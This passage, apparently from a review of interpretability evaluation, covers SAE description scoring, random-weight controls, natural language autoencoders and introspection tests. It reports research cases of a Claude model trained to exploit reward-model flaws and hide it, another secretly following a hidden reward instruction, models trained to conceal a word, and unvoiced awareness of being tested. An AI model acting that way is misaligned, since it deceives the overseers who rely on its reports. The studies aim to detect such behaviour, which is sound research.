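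The finding matters even if no model took a shortcut, because a score that a rule can reach without the description isn't evidence that the description is good. Chen proposes reporting the best score any rule gets on the same items without using the description. Chen also proposes shuffling the descriptions, so that each feature is scored with another feature's description. If shuffling hardly lowers the score, the score did not come from the descriptions.

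To show that a scorer can pass, Chen cut new passages from ordinary web text, with the strongest activation at a random position. Always predicting the centre token now gave a correlation of 0.003. Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers, scored 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones. Jev's developer hasn't disclosed how it works or what it was trained on, but an open model, Llama 3.1 8B, showed a similar contrast, scoring 0.194 with the real descriptions and 0.019 with shuffled ones. Both models were therefore using the descriptions. However, Llama's score was not significantly different from the 0.171 reached by a rule that used the true activations to choose the best fixed position for each feature.

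Jev had scored 0.478 for the same features on Neuronpedia's passages. The drop to 0.331 can't be attributed entirely to the missing cue, because the new passages were also longer and had a different mix of active and inactive ones. The features' rankings stayed fairly similar, with a correlation of 0.73. Chen's preregistered test did not show that the cue distorts rankings, but it covered only 49 features and could easily have missed a modest effect.

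The risk seems greater when developers train a scorer on such passages. Chen trained a small model on Neuronpedia's passages, and it scored 0.526 on new features. The same model scored 0.438, or 83% as much, when trained without descriptions.

### Descriptions of a model that has learned nothing

A description can be right, and its score reliable and free of leaks, while the feature is of no interest. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested for this by training SAEs on language models with random weights. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and compared five versions of each:

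- the ordinary trained model;
- the model at step 0, with the random weights it had before training;
- a model with every weight replaced by a random number, drawn to match the average and spread of the trained weights;
- the same, but with the trained embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent each token as it enters the model;
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random numbers in place of every token, so that a word never had the same representation twice.

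For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B described 100 random features and scored the descriptions, mainly by fuzzing. On the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. Only the control scored close to chance. Training made more difference on the smallest models, where the randomised versions scored relatively low. The scores were still similar when the team trained some of the SAEs on ten times as much text.

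When Adebayo and colleagues randomised an image classifier, some heat maps stayed the same, which was worrying. The SAEs here learned different features from the random models than from the trained ones, and the descriptions differed too, but the average score stayed the same. The test therefore counts against the score as evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned.

Many features of the random models responded to just one word. One was active on "tasks", whether the text was about cryptocurrency or cell biology. Another was active on "Stark", as in Starkville, Tony Stark and a company called Stark Raving Solutions. Its description, however, was about people or entities with authority over something. Someone who read only that description might think the SAE had found an abstract concept in a model that had learned nothing.

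To measure how far a feature depends on single words, Heap and colleagues used the entropy of its activations over tokens:

*H* = −Σ *pⱼ* log₂ *pⱼ*

Here *pⱼ* is token *j*'s share of the feature's total activation in the passages that activate it most. The entropy is 0 for a feature that is active only on "tasks" and 2 for one that is equally active on four different tokens.

Entropy did separate the models. It rose from layer to layer in the trained ones, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things, but in the randomised ones it was usually lower and did not rise in the same way. High entropy does not prove abstraction, however, because the control had consistently high entropy and its features responded to nothing describable. The trained model stood out because some of its features had both high entropy and a high score, meaning that they responded to many different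 words but still fit one description.

Heap and colleagues raise one reply to their own experiment, which is that random networks preserve the structure of their input. Suppose a token's representation is a mixture *Dz*, where *z* says which few of many possible components are present and *D* turns them into a list of numbers. A layer of random weights *W* changes this to *WDz*, which is still a mixture of the same few components. An SAE may be able to recover them, and "the word 'tasks'" would then be a correct description of a real feature of the random network. In some of their small experiments, random networks also seemed to make this structure more pronounced. They don't determine how much either effect explains their results.

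The reply seems right, but if the high scores on random models are deserved, they can't show that an SAE has found anything a model learned in training. Heap and colleagues claim no more than this, and they don't deny that SAEs find more in trained models. They cite earlier work in which trained and random networks were easier to tell apart, including a study of one-layer language models by Bricken and colleagues and one of chess-playing models by Karvonen and colleagues. A researcher who reports scores for a trained model can run the same SAE procedure on a randomised copy, and claim as learned only what exceeds the copy's results.

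An SAE can also score well on average while its most active features have poor descriptions, because an ordinary average gives these features the same weight as ones that hardly ever activate. Zhang and Wang evaluated hundreds of SAEs and found that the features with the largest share of the total activation were systematically harder to interpret, and more often near-duplicates of one another. In a typical SAE, the ten most frequently active features out of thousands produced 7.8% of the activation on a given input, and in some SAEs they produced over 30%.

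### Changing the activations

A feature or neuron can also be very active without having much effect on the model's output. Huang and colleagues tested whether descriptions of GPT-2's neurons predict how the neurons affect its output. Suppose a neuron's description is "years". The model completes "The year after 2000 is" with 2001, and "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The researchers rerun the second prompt with the neuron set to its activation from the first. If the neuron carries the year for this task, the model should now answer 2001 instead of 2024.

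They found no task in which changing a single neuron had the expected effect, so they also changed groups of neurons. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, putting a verb in the past tense and naming a country's capital. For each task, they ranked the neurons in three ways: by GPT-4's descriptions and the scores of those descriptions, by how closely the neurons' activations followed the concept in the test prompts, and at random. They then changed the top 1% of neurons, the top 6%, and so on up to all of them.

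On most tasks, the neurons chosen by description had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones. The exception was number neurons, which did better than random ones but far worse than neurons chosen by their activations. In the first layer, the top fifth of neurons by activation accounted for 80% of the effect. Someone who used the descriptions to decide which neurons to edit would usually have done just as well by choosing at random.

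The neurons chosen by activation succeeded, so these layers evidently contain groups of neurons that carry the concepts, and choosing neurons by their descriptions missed them. Part of the problem may therefore be that the descriptions are inaccurate, as their precision of 64% already indicated, rather than that accurately described neurons have no effect.

A failed intervention is also weaker evidence than a successful one. Two neurons might both be described as "numerical values" when one detects numbers and the other compares them, and a test built around comparison would miss the one that detects them. Huang and colleagues accept that some untried task might always show a description to be right, but argue that each failure makes this less likely. Their results are for single neurons and groups of neurons in an old model, and SAE features may do better.

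This control takes more work than the others. Repeating a draw, shuffling descriptions and randomising weights need little more than extra computing time, and the same program can do them for any feature. For an intervention like this one, a researcher has to find a task that depends on the concept and that the model performs perfectly. Huang and colleagues did this for four kinds of concept, which together covered 27% of GPT-4's descriptions.

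## When a model describes its own activations, what checks the description?

Automated interpretability produces general descriptions. "Film titles" covers every text on which a feature is active, so a researcher can test it on new passages. To learn what a model represents at one moment in one conversation, researchers can give the activation from that moment, which is a list of numbers, to a language model and have it write a description. The model that produced the activation is the target, and the model that describes it is the verbalizer, which is often a copy of the target. The description applies only to that activation, so researchers can't test it on new passages and have had to find other checks.

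### Putting activations into a prompt

One way to get a description is to copy an activation from one run into the prompt of another, much as in activation patching. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Millicent Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) describes two such methods from 2024, Patchscopes and SelfIE. The researcher runs the target model on a sentence, saves the activation at the last token, and inserts it into a second prompt, such as "The name of the city is", which the verbalizer completes. The verbalizer needs no training if it is a copy of the target, but if it is a different model, the researcher first has to fit a conversion between the two models' activations.

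Later methods train the verbalizer to answer questions about activations. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) gives it the activations of every token at one layer, and Activation Oracles are a more recent version. The training examples come from conversations where the researcher knows what the activations should contain. In one example, a user tells the model to build its next reply around a paradox from quantum mechanics. The researcher trains the verbalizer on activations from that conversation, a question about how the assistant engages the user, and the answer that it presents such paradoxes.

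This training works only where researchers already know the answer, and the question can help the verbalizer guess. When researchers at Anthropic trained their own activation oracles, simple rewordings of a question changed the scores by up to 10%. One oracle, when asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, gave an unrelated story about users choosing a memorable brand name.

### From activation to text and back

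The natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic published in May 2026, needs no questions or known answers. One model, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a few short paragraphs. A second model, the reconstructor, reads only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. Anthropic considers a description good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction, and trains both models to improve that accuracy. Both start as copies of the target model, but the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation comes from.

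If *h* is the activation, *z* the description and *AR*(*z*) the reconstruction, the training minimises the average squared distance between the original and the copy:

loss = average of ‖*h* − *AR*(*z*)‖²

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* reports the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − loss / average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

Here *h̄* is the average activation. The reconstructor would get an FVE of 0 by always outputting that average, and an FVE of 1 by reproducing every activation exactly. If the average squared distance is 0.5 between the activations and *h̄*, and 0.15 between the activations and their reconstructions, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

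This objective doesn't require the text to be readable, or even to be about the activation. The team therefore gave the verbalizer and reconstructor a warm start by first training them on descriptions from Claude Opus 4.5. Claude read snippets of text and described what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" where each one stopped. This warm start gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model also helped keep the text readable. In early experiments without the warm start, the text became garbled in some runs even though the FVE rose.

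### Why a good match does not make each sentence true

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction tests whether a text holds enough information to identify an activation, and that a text can pass this test while describing the activation wrongly. In the same way, the staff of a café may all know which customer "the Italian" is, even if he comes from Malta.

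An early result from Chalnev, who developed a similar method independently, fits their argument. His model's descriptions matched the right activation out of 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), he took this to show mainly that the cycle was working, "not that the descriptions are good". Simple linear classifiers were better than his verbalizer at sorting the same activations into categories.

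A false sentence can survive the training in two ways. In the first, the sentence carries true information that the reconstructor decodes but a reader does not. Anthropic's team ran an NLA on a text about Korean historical records, and the description named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a source the text did not mention. If the verbalizer often outputs that name when the subject is Korean history, the reconstructor can learn to use it as a sign of the subject. The reconstructor then rebuilds the activation accurately, while a reader believes that the text cited the *Sillok*.

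In the other, the false detail barely lowers the FVE. Suppose the part of the activation that encodes which king a passage is about has a squared length of 0.01, and that with the right king the FVE is 0.7, as in the example above. Leaving the king out raises the squared error from 0.15 to 0.16 and lowers the FVE to 0.68. Naming the wrong king raises the error to 0.17 and lowers the FVE to 0.66, if the reconstructor uses the name as given and the two kings' directions are unrelated. But a reconstructor trained on many wrong names can learn to ignore names, and then a wrong name has no effect on the FVE. The warm start may also have encouraged such details, because its instructions invited Claude to include specific examples from the text.

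The same arithmetic applies when a description leaves something out. The part of an activation that represents that the model may be in a safety test might matter a great deal to a researcher but make up only a tiny share of the whole.

### How far Anthropic's evidence answers the worry

The team checked for a hidden code by rewriting the descriptions before giving them to the reconstructor. Shuffling the points, paraphrasing them and translating them into French each lowered the FVE only slightly, and the gap did not widen during training. These changes would have broken a code that depended on exact wording or order. They would not expose a false claim such as "the text cites the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*", because a careful French translation of it is still false and equally informative to the reconstructor. Compressing the descriptions to two or three sentences, or removing contradictory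 claims, lowered the FVE substantially, but these changes also remove information.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) approaches the same problem by scoring descriptions with two reconstructors, the one trained alongside the verbalizer and an independent one. If the original pair relies on a private convention, the descriptions should help the first reconstructor more than the independent one, unless the independent one has learned the convention from the same descriptions. The paper also judges each claim in a description separately, on whether it is true of the activation and grounded in it.

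Anthropic's team similarly checked the descriptions' claims about the input text, which anyone can verify. Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted the claims and judged them. A substantial share were false, and that share stayed roughly flat throughout training, even as reconstruction improved. Claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. Most of the false claims had some connection with the text, but some had none. For example, a description of a couplet about a hungry rabbit quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the prompt.

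The researchers then deleted claims from the descriptions one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average than deleting false ones, but the pattern was too noisy to show whether any given claim was true. Among the false claims, deleting those related to the text worsened the reconstruction more than deleting unrelated ones. We would expect this if some false claims carry true information, so the training seems to reward at least some claims that mislead readers.

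Checking for repetition was more practical. When the team ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of a text, claims that appeared at several of them were more likely to be true. The team recommends looking for recurring themes in the descriptions and treating individual details with suspicion. However, both rules are based on claims about the input, and they may not hold for claims about the model's reasoning, which nobody can check directly.

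For a broader test, the team built five evaluations, each designed so that they knew something the activation should contain. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models they studied, though sometimes only slightly, as when the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86% on a classification task. Descriptions therefore tend to become more informative as reconstruction improves. But the team concedes that a language model given the whole input would probably do well on all five evaluations, so a high score can't show that the description contains anything beyond the input.

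The experiments with edited descriptions go further, because they test whether the target uses what the description mentions. The team gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it normally completes with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before any of the second line exists, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and passed both versions to the reconstructor. They subtracted one reconstruction from the other to get a direction, Δ, and added it to the target's activation at the line break:

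*h* → *h* + *α*‖*h*‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

The number *α* sets the strength. With a large enough *α*, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and usually chose "mouse" or "house". The method worked only about half the time, and some of the verses were odd. Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on Claude Haiku 3.5 at a layer where earlier research had located the planning.

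Adding a mouse-like direction might make any model write about mice, so the team also tried an edit that did not mention the outcome. They gave Opus 4.6 a hidden instruction that even numbers earn a reward, and a user then asked for a random odd number. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference, it gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random direction. The set-up is fragile, and the behaviour did not seem to replicate on the public version of the model.

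These results make a purely private code very unlikely, since the reconstructor evidently gives "penalty" roughly its ordinary meaning. They are weaker evidence that the original description was true. The reconstructor is built from a language model that had learned what "mouse" and "penalty" mean before it was trained on any descriptions, so the edit might produce a useful direction even if the verbalizer's claim about a rabbit was false. A stricter control than a random direction would be to edit a false claim in the same way and see whether steering works less well.

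Independent evidence is more convincing. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any. The team therefore suspected that some training examples paired prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language, and later found such examples. In another case, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and the model reported 491 without comment. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand. Attribution graphs, which trace the effects of SAE features on an output, supported this. Because these cases were selected, they show that descriptions can lead to correct discoveries, but not how often they do.

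When there was no outside record to check a claim against, the team tested whether the descriptions changed when they should. They took 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and counted the model as aware of being tested in that response if the description of any token suggested it. By this measure, the model was aware in more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those it had never expressed suspicion in writing. In ordinary conversations with users, the rate was below 1%. The rate rose when the team steered the model towards the idea of a test and fell when they steered it away, and making the prompts more realistic never raised it. But on a test that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the rate was lower than the rate at which the model wrote that it suspected a test. The team therefore uses the measure only to compare conditions, and does not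 take a rate of 20% to mean that the model thinks there is a 20% chance it is being tested.

### Reading the activation, the input or its own memory

A verbalizer's answer can be true without revealing anything new about the target. The verbalizer may recover the input text from the activation and answer from that, or it may use facts from its own training. Millicent Li and colleagues call information privileged if a researcher can get it only from the target's internals, and they tested whether verbalizers convey any.

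The first test used a benchmark from earlier work, with questions about facts such as a country's currency, an athlete's sport or a star's constellation. For comparison, the same model also answered the questions from the original text, without activations. With Llama 3.1 8B as both target and verbalizer, average accuracy was 64% for LIT and 38% for Patchscopes. The model without activations also got 64%, and with Ministral 8B it got 68%, more than either method. A high score on this benchmark is therefore no evidence that a verbalizer has extracted anything from the target beyond the text.

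Next they trained a model on 8.8 million passages to rebuild an input from its activations. A second model then answered the questions from the rebuilt text. Given one layer's activations for all the tokens, this two-step method equalled or beat LIT at the same layer on four of the six categories. The activations evidently hold enough of the input for a verbalizer to succeed by rebuilding the text and answering from it, although the experiment doesn't prove that LIT does so.

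In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found the same weakness in a different kind of test. Earlier researchers had computed labels from a model's activations, shown the model some labelled examples, and taken its success at labelling new ones as a sign of introspection. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the model's first-layer representation of the input, before any processing, and the classifiers did at least as well as the model. When they randomised the labels in one version of the test, so they no longer matched the text's meaning, the model's accuracy dropped almost to what it would get by always giving the most common answer.

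To separate the target's knowledge from the verbalizer's, Millicent Li and colleagues invented people. They trained a target on made-up biographies that gave each person a country, a favourite food, a favourite sport and so on. The verbalizer had never seen the biographies, so it could know these facts only by reading them from the target's activations. In one version, the facts fitted the stereotypes that go with the names. In another, the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, and in a third, both names and facts were fantasy. For the question about a person's country, Llama's accuracy was as follows:

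| Facts in the biographies | No activations | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the names | 36% | 17% | 72% |
| Shuffled | 2% | 9% | 3% |
| Fantasy | 0% | 0% | 0% |

LIT's 72% is weak evidence that it read facts from the target's activations, because the facts in that test fit the names. When the verbalizers were given activations from a target trained on shuffled facts, their answers matched the original stereotyped facts better than the ones the target had learned. With fantasy facts, both methods scored zero on all six attributes.

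The researchers then reversed the arrangement by teaching fantasy facts to the verbalizer but not to the target. A verbalizer that only reported the target's knowledge would have scored zero. LIT scored between 12% and 45%, depending on the attribute, and Patchscopes between 24% and 50%. Some correct answers may have been guesses, since no attribute had more than ten possible answers in this version. But the target had not been trained on those answers, so the verbalizer must have supplied them itself.

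The zeros in the table are harder to interpret than these false positives. The researchers confirmed that the target had learned the biographies, but a model can learn a fact without every activation containing it. In a later version, they trained a linear classifier to read the facts directly from the target's activations, and it was right only 18% to 38% of the time, so the verbalizers may have failed partly because the activations contained little of this information. The experiments also used models with 8 billion weights and methods older than NLAs.

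NLAs are vulnerable too. Anthropic's team notes that the descriptions sometimes quote the input word for word, though a description of under 500 tokens can't reproduce a longer text in full. The verbalizer's own knowledge is a more serious problem for one of the best-known results. In that experiment, an AI agent had to work out the hidden motive of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. The model had been trained on invented documents about flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and then trained to exploit those flaws and hide that it was doing so. Anthropic reports that the agent succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and no access to the training data, and less than 3% of the time with other tools.

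The NLA's training text did not include the invented documents, but the verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model, which had learned from them. The verbalizer might therefore mention flawed reward models because of that earlier training, whatever the activation contains. This hardly matters to an auditor, since the knowledge was in the misaligned model, but it matters a good deal if the result is used as evidence that NLAs read activations. Giving the same verbalizer activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would help to test this. If the descriptions still mentioned flawed reward models, those mentions would be coming from the verbalizer.

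In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether an NLA's descriptions come from the activations. They used models that had been separately trained to conceal a word, subtracted the original model's activations from those of each trained model, and gave the difference to an NLA. The subtraction should remove much of what both models take from the input. The descriptions revealed the word for most of the models, and training the NLA on such differences improved the results even for word-concealing models that were not in its training data. The NLA could not have learned those models' words in advance, so it probably got them from the activations.

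### Does a model have special access to itself?

Anyone who wants a model described has to choose a verbalizer, and the target itself is an obvious candidate. Belinda Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, propose that models trained to explain their own computations do so more accurately than other models trained for the same job. They call this the privileged access hypothesis. To test it, they trained several models to describe what activates the SAE features of Llama 3.1 8B. A language model judged how well the new descriptions matched existing ones, and the team used a simulation score for the target's ordinary activations, which the models had not trained on. Both scores are out of 100:

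| Model that writes the descriptions | SAE features | Ordinary activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, the target itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, untrained conversion | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, pre-trained conversion | 74.1 | 33.8 |

The target beat both Qwen and a much larger model from its own family. But the judge's scores depend on existing labels, which are imperfect. When the team examined 100 descriptions that had scored zero, they attributed more than 40% of the failures to bad labels and about 27% to clear mistakes by the model they had trained.

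Singh and colleagues accept the pattern but dispute that it is evidence of introspection. They argue that a model can already process its own activations because it computes with them all the time, while a different model first has to learn to convert them. The target's advantage would then come from shared architecture. They make this argument in one paragraph and do not test it.

The table largely supports them. Llama 3 8B is a different model from the target, but it has the same architecture and very similar training, and it did just as well. The 70B model improved greatly once the researchers pre-trained its conversion to align the two models' activations. Belinda Li and colleagues themselves suggest that similar activations explain which models do well. Results from Millicent Li and colleagues also support this explanation, since LIT's accuracy on currencies fell from 79% to zero when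 Ministral read Llama's activations.

The format of the activations does not as easily explain the result of another experiment by Belinda Li and colleagues. They gave Qwen3 8B multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as "Hint: A", and trained models to predict whether Qwen's answer would change without the hint. Qwen predicted its own behaviour exactly right 83% of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B predicted Qwen's 58% of the time. The task uses only text, so Llama did not have to convert another model's activations. The advantage of self-explanations in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* also involved only text, and it held even against explanations by stronger models from other families.

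Sharing weights with the target could still explain this without any self-monitoring. Qwen may compute how it would answer the question without the hint and report the result, much as a person can find out whether a joke makes them laugh by telling it to themselves. Singh and colleagues, discussing this possibility for similar experiments, grant that such self-simulation uses information an outsider lacks. But they reserve "introspection" for cases where a model represents its own states as states, which a correct prediction doesn't require.

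Singh and colleagues' experiments on injected thoughts show why correct reports alone can't establish that a model is describing its own activations. Previous work had found that models could sometimes tell when researchers had added a concept to their activations. Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt urged the model to talk about the concept but nothing was injected. Gemma 3 27B reported an injected thought in 48.5% of these trials, and in only 10.9% of the trials with a real injection. It never reported one in trials with neither an injection nor a misleading prompt. Without the misleading prompts, the test would have made the model look cautious but accurate.

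An experiment to test whether a model has special access to its own activations would need models that have learned different facts but whose activations share a format. Researchers could teach two copies of one model different facts about the same invented people. The copies' activations should keep nearly the same format, and Anthropic's team has noticed that NLAs transfer well between versions of a model, though it did not study this carefully. Each copy would then learn to describe the activations of both. If only the shared format matters, the first copy should describe the second copy's activations as well as the second copy does.

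Even if the second copy did better, it might still be repeating facts it had learned. The researchers would also have to change its activations to encode a different answer from the one it was taught. A verbalizer would then give the new answer if it reads the activations and the old one if it relies on memory.

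## Can researchers trust their own reading of the results?

Researchers also judge their own results by eye, which Mohseni and colleagues call qualitative self-interpretation. They often print a few explanations for readers to judge too, such as a row of heat maps or the sentences that activate a neuron most. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) presents some of its SAE features this way and calls them a "cherry-picked selection". It also automates part of the reading by having GPT-5 mini describe a feature from examples that activate it, then grade how well the same examples fit the description it wrote.

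Choosing which examples to show can alone make a bad method look good. Suppose a method gives a sensible heat map for one photo in twenty and nonsense for the rest. A researcher with 1,000 photos will have about 50 good maps and needs only four for a figure. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, point out that researchers can select examples this way unintentionally. They also compare looking at visualizations to a Rorschach test, in which people report what they see in inkblots. A researcher who expects a neuron to detect wheels will tend to see them in its visualizations.

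It is often unclear what would count as a bad result. A researcher can take a heat map that marks the bird as a sign that the classifier has learned to recognise birds, and one that marks the sky as a sign that it takes a shortcut, as the husky classifier did with snow. Because the researcher can report either map as a success, neither is much evidence that the method works.

A study with recruited subjects can favour the wrong explanations even if the researchers choose the examples and the measure beforehand and the participants don't know which answer the researchers want. Mohseni and colleagues cite Herman's worry that people prefer simplified explanations, so relying on their judgement may reward persuasive explanations over transparent ones. Researchers who judge their own work probably share that preference.

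Random sampling keeps researchers from picking favorable examples. For *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), researchers read through a random sample of 50 neurons and 50 SAE features and found the neurons much harder to interpret. Automated scores for 100 of each showed the same difference. But readers' expectations can still affect their judgments if they know which examples are neurons and which are features.

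### One neuron, three concepts

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, began with the usual method of reading the examples that activate a neuron most. BERT is a language model from 2018 that can represent a sentence as 768 numbers, and they treated each number as the activation of one neuron. Of 164,246 questions from the website Quora, the ones that activated neuron 221 most asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears, so the neuron seemed to respond to song titles, or perhaps to questions worded in that way.

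In Wikipedia passages, the same neuron responded most to sentences that begin with a date. In novels, it responded to descriptions of people taking things out, such as a document from a briefcase or a business card from a pocket. A researcher with only one of these datasets would have seen a clear pattern and had no reason to doubt it.

To find out how common this was, the team read sets of ten sentences from four datasets. Each set contained either the top ten sentences for a randomly chosen neuron, the top ten for a random direction (an arbitrary mixture of all the neurons), or ten random sentences. Two people read each set without knowing whether it was a top ten or a random ten.

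| How the team chose the sentences | Sets | Both readers found a pattern | Readers disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The readers seldom agreed on a pattern in the random sentences, so most of the patterns they found elsewhere were real. But they found patterns about as often for arbitrary mixtures as for neurons, so a clear pattern is no evidence that a neuron is a more meaningful unit than an arbitrary mixture. The samples are small, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the paper gives no confidence intervals, so neurons may show clear patterns somewhat more or less often than arbitrary mixtures do.

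In this experiment, the researchers read the sets themselves. Their reading is good evidence because they hid from themselves how they had chosen each set, and included sets in which there should have been little to find.

Part of the explanation is that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the ones furthest out in any direction are often alike. They can share a pattern that the direction itself doesn't represent. The four datasets also occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, so each has a different group of similar sentences at its edge. Some of the patterns probably came from the readers, since one reader found an average of 1.6 per set and another found 0.56.

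Neuron 221 could still have one real speciality. If it responds most strongly to questions about songs, sentences with dates may rank highest in Wikipedia only because Wikipedia contains few such questions. The team's data are evidence against this explanation for some neurons but not all. When they compared a neuron's top ten activations in two datasets, the ranges overlapped 38% of the time, so in those cases unrelated sentences activated the neuron about equally strongly.

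Bolukbasi and colleagues also found that BERT's neurons carry some consistent information. For 1.9% of the neuron-word pairs they tested, the word became steadily more or less common as the neuron's activation rose, in all four datasets. That is far more than chance would produce. But a reader would struggle to find these patterns in the ten sentences that activate a neuron most, because those sentences tend to have other things in common too.

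They recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) addresses this by checking that each neuron's top prompts come from at least two parts of a large mixed collection of text, but acknowledges that the illusion could still occur.

### What would show that the explanation is wrong?

Leavitt and Morcos want researchers to state falsifiable hypotheses, meaning that some possible result would show them to be wrong. They illustrate this with four versions of a claim about neurons that respond to one particular feature, such as curves:

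- **Very weak:** Such neurons are the foundation of how networks function. No experiment can test this, because nobody has said what "foundation" means.
- **Weak:** If responding to particular features matters, we should find neurons that do it. This is testable, but finding some shows only that they exist, and a few might exist by chance.
- **Average:** If such neurons are necessary for the best accuracy, removing them should lower it.
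- **Strong:** Removing neurons that respond to curves should lower accuracy on round objects, and lower it more the more selective the neurons are. If the network instead spreads curves over many neurons, removing that combination should do more damage than removing single neurons.

A row of curved shapes that activate a neuron supports only the weak version. The gap between the weak and average versions can be large. Leavitt and Morcos describe a neuron, found by Radford and colleagues, that tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Donnelly and Roegiest later removed the neuron, and the network could still detect sentiment almost as well as before. Other neurons may have carried the same information, so the result doesn't prove that this one did nothing.

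Leavitt and Morcos trained image classifiers with a penalty on neurons that respond to only some classes of image. The networks still worked with few such neurons, and some became more accurate. Researchers had spent years collecting examples of these neurons because they were easy to understand, but how easy a neuron is to understand is a poor guide to whether the network needs it.

A plausible description of a feature can fail even a simple test. *SAEExplainer* (2026) generated passages from Neuronpedia's description of one feature as responding to web development instructions. None of the passages activated the feature, which turned out to respond to the programming language Dart. Another feature, supposedly for third-person singular verbs, responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. Both cases were chosen to showcase the paper's own method, so they can't show how often the older descriptions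 fail.

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) agree that causal claims are easier to falsify, but think many current ones still fall short. Changing a feature often alters several behaviours. The same change may work on one input and fail on a similar one, and several features may seem to control the same behaviour.

They also show how a claim can be impossible to test on the available data. Suppose that in a translation model's training data, all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. A neuron that makes the model choose the Spanish masculine article *el* might respond to doctors, which would be a bias, or to men, which would not. Both descriptions fit every training sentence. A researcher would need a sentence about a female doctor to tell them apart.

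### What looking is good for

Leavitt and Morcos still call intuition "an indispensable first step", but they advise researchers to be most sceptical of the pictures that feel most satisfying. They suggest showing where an example falls among all the others and placing it next to a baseline, such as an edge detector's output.

Olah and Jermyn argue in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* that qualitative work may be more central to interpretability than to more mature fields. Young sciences often begin with observations that nobody can yet quantify. For example, the discovery of cells led to measurements such as white blood cell counts only decades later. A researcher who insisted on a score from the start might never have noticed the cells.

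The comparison is fair, but other people with microscopes could choose which cells to look at. Readers of a figure with four selected heat maps can't make that kind of choice unless the researchers also publish every feature, or a random sample of them.

Researchers also come up with most of the hypotheses worth testing by looking at results. Anthropic's team began to suspect the training data after reading descriptions that mentioned Russian, and the faulty examples they then found in that data were the evidence.

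### Published explanations as an answer key

Researchers could put more trust in an explanation if someone else had reached it independently. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) looked for such agreement by comparing an AI agent's explanations of parts of language models with ones that human experts had already published.

The explanations describe circuits, which are sets of components in a model that together carry out a task. Most of these components are attention heads, which copy information from earlier words to later ones. The best-known circuit, in GPT-2, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In the published explanation, some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from "John", and others copy "Mary" to the output.

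Haklay and colleagues used six circuit analyses, covering 8 to 64 components each. They told an agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 which components belonged to each circuit and asked it to work out what each component did. The agent could check which words a head attended to, see which next words the head's output favoured, and patch in activations from other prompts. It ran about 14 such checks per component and revised its hypotheses as it went. Claude then grouped the components that seemed to do the same job.

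GPT-5 judged the agent's explanation of a component by matching it to one of the experts' descriptions of the groups in that circuit. The explanation counted as correct if GPT-5 picked the group where the experts had put the component. Because this is a multiple-choice test, an explanation can pass by being vaguely closer to the right description than to the others. One circuit had only two groups, so a judge that guessed would be right half the time.

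The agent seemed competitive with the experts, although it didn't match them consistently. A simpler system did about as well. It gave Claude a fixed set of results and had it explain each component in one go, with no chance to test its ideas. The agent designed new prompts to check whether its hypotheses held more widely, but this didn't count toward its score.

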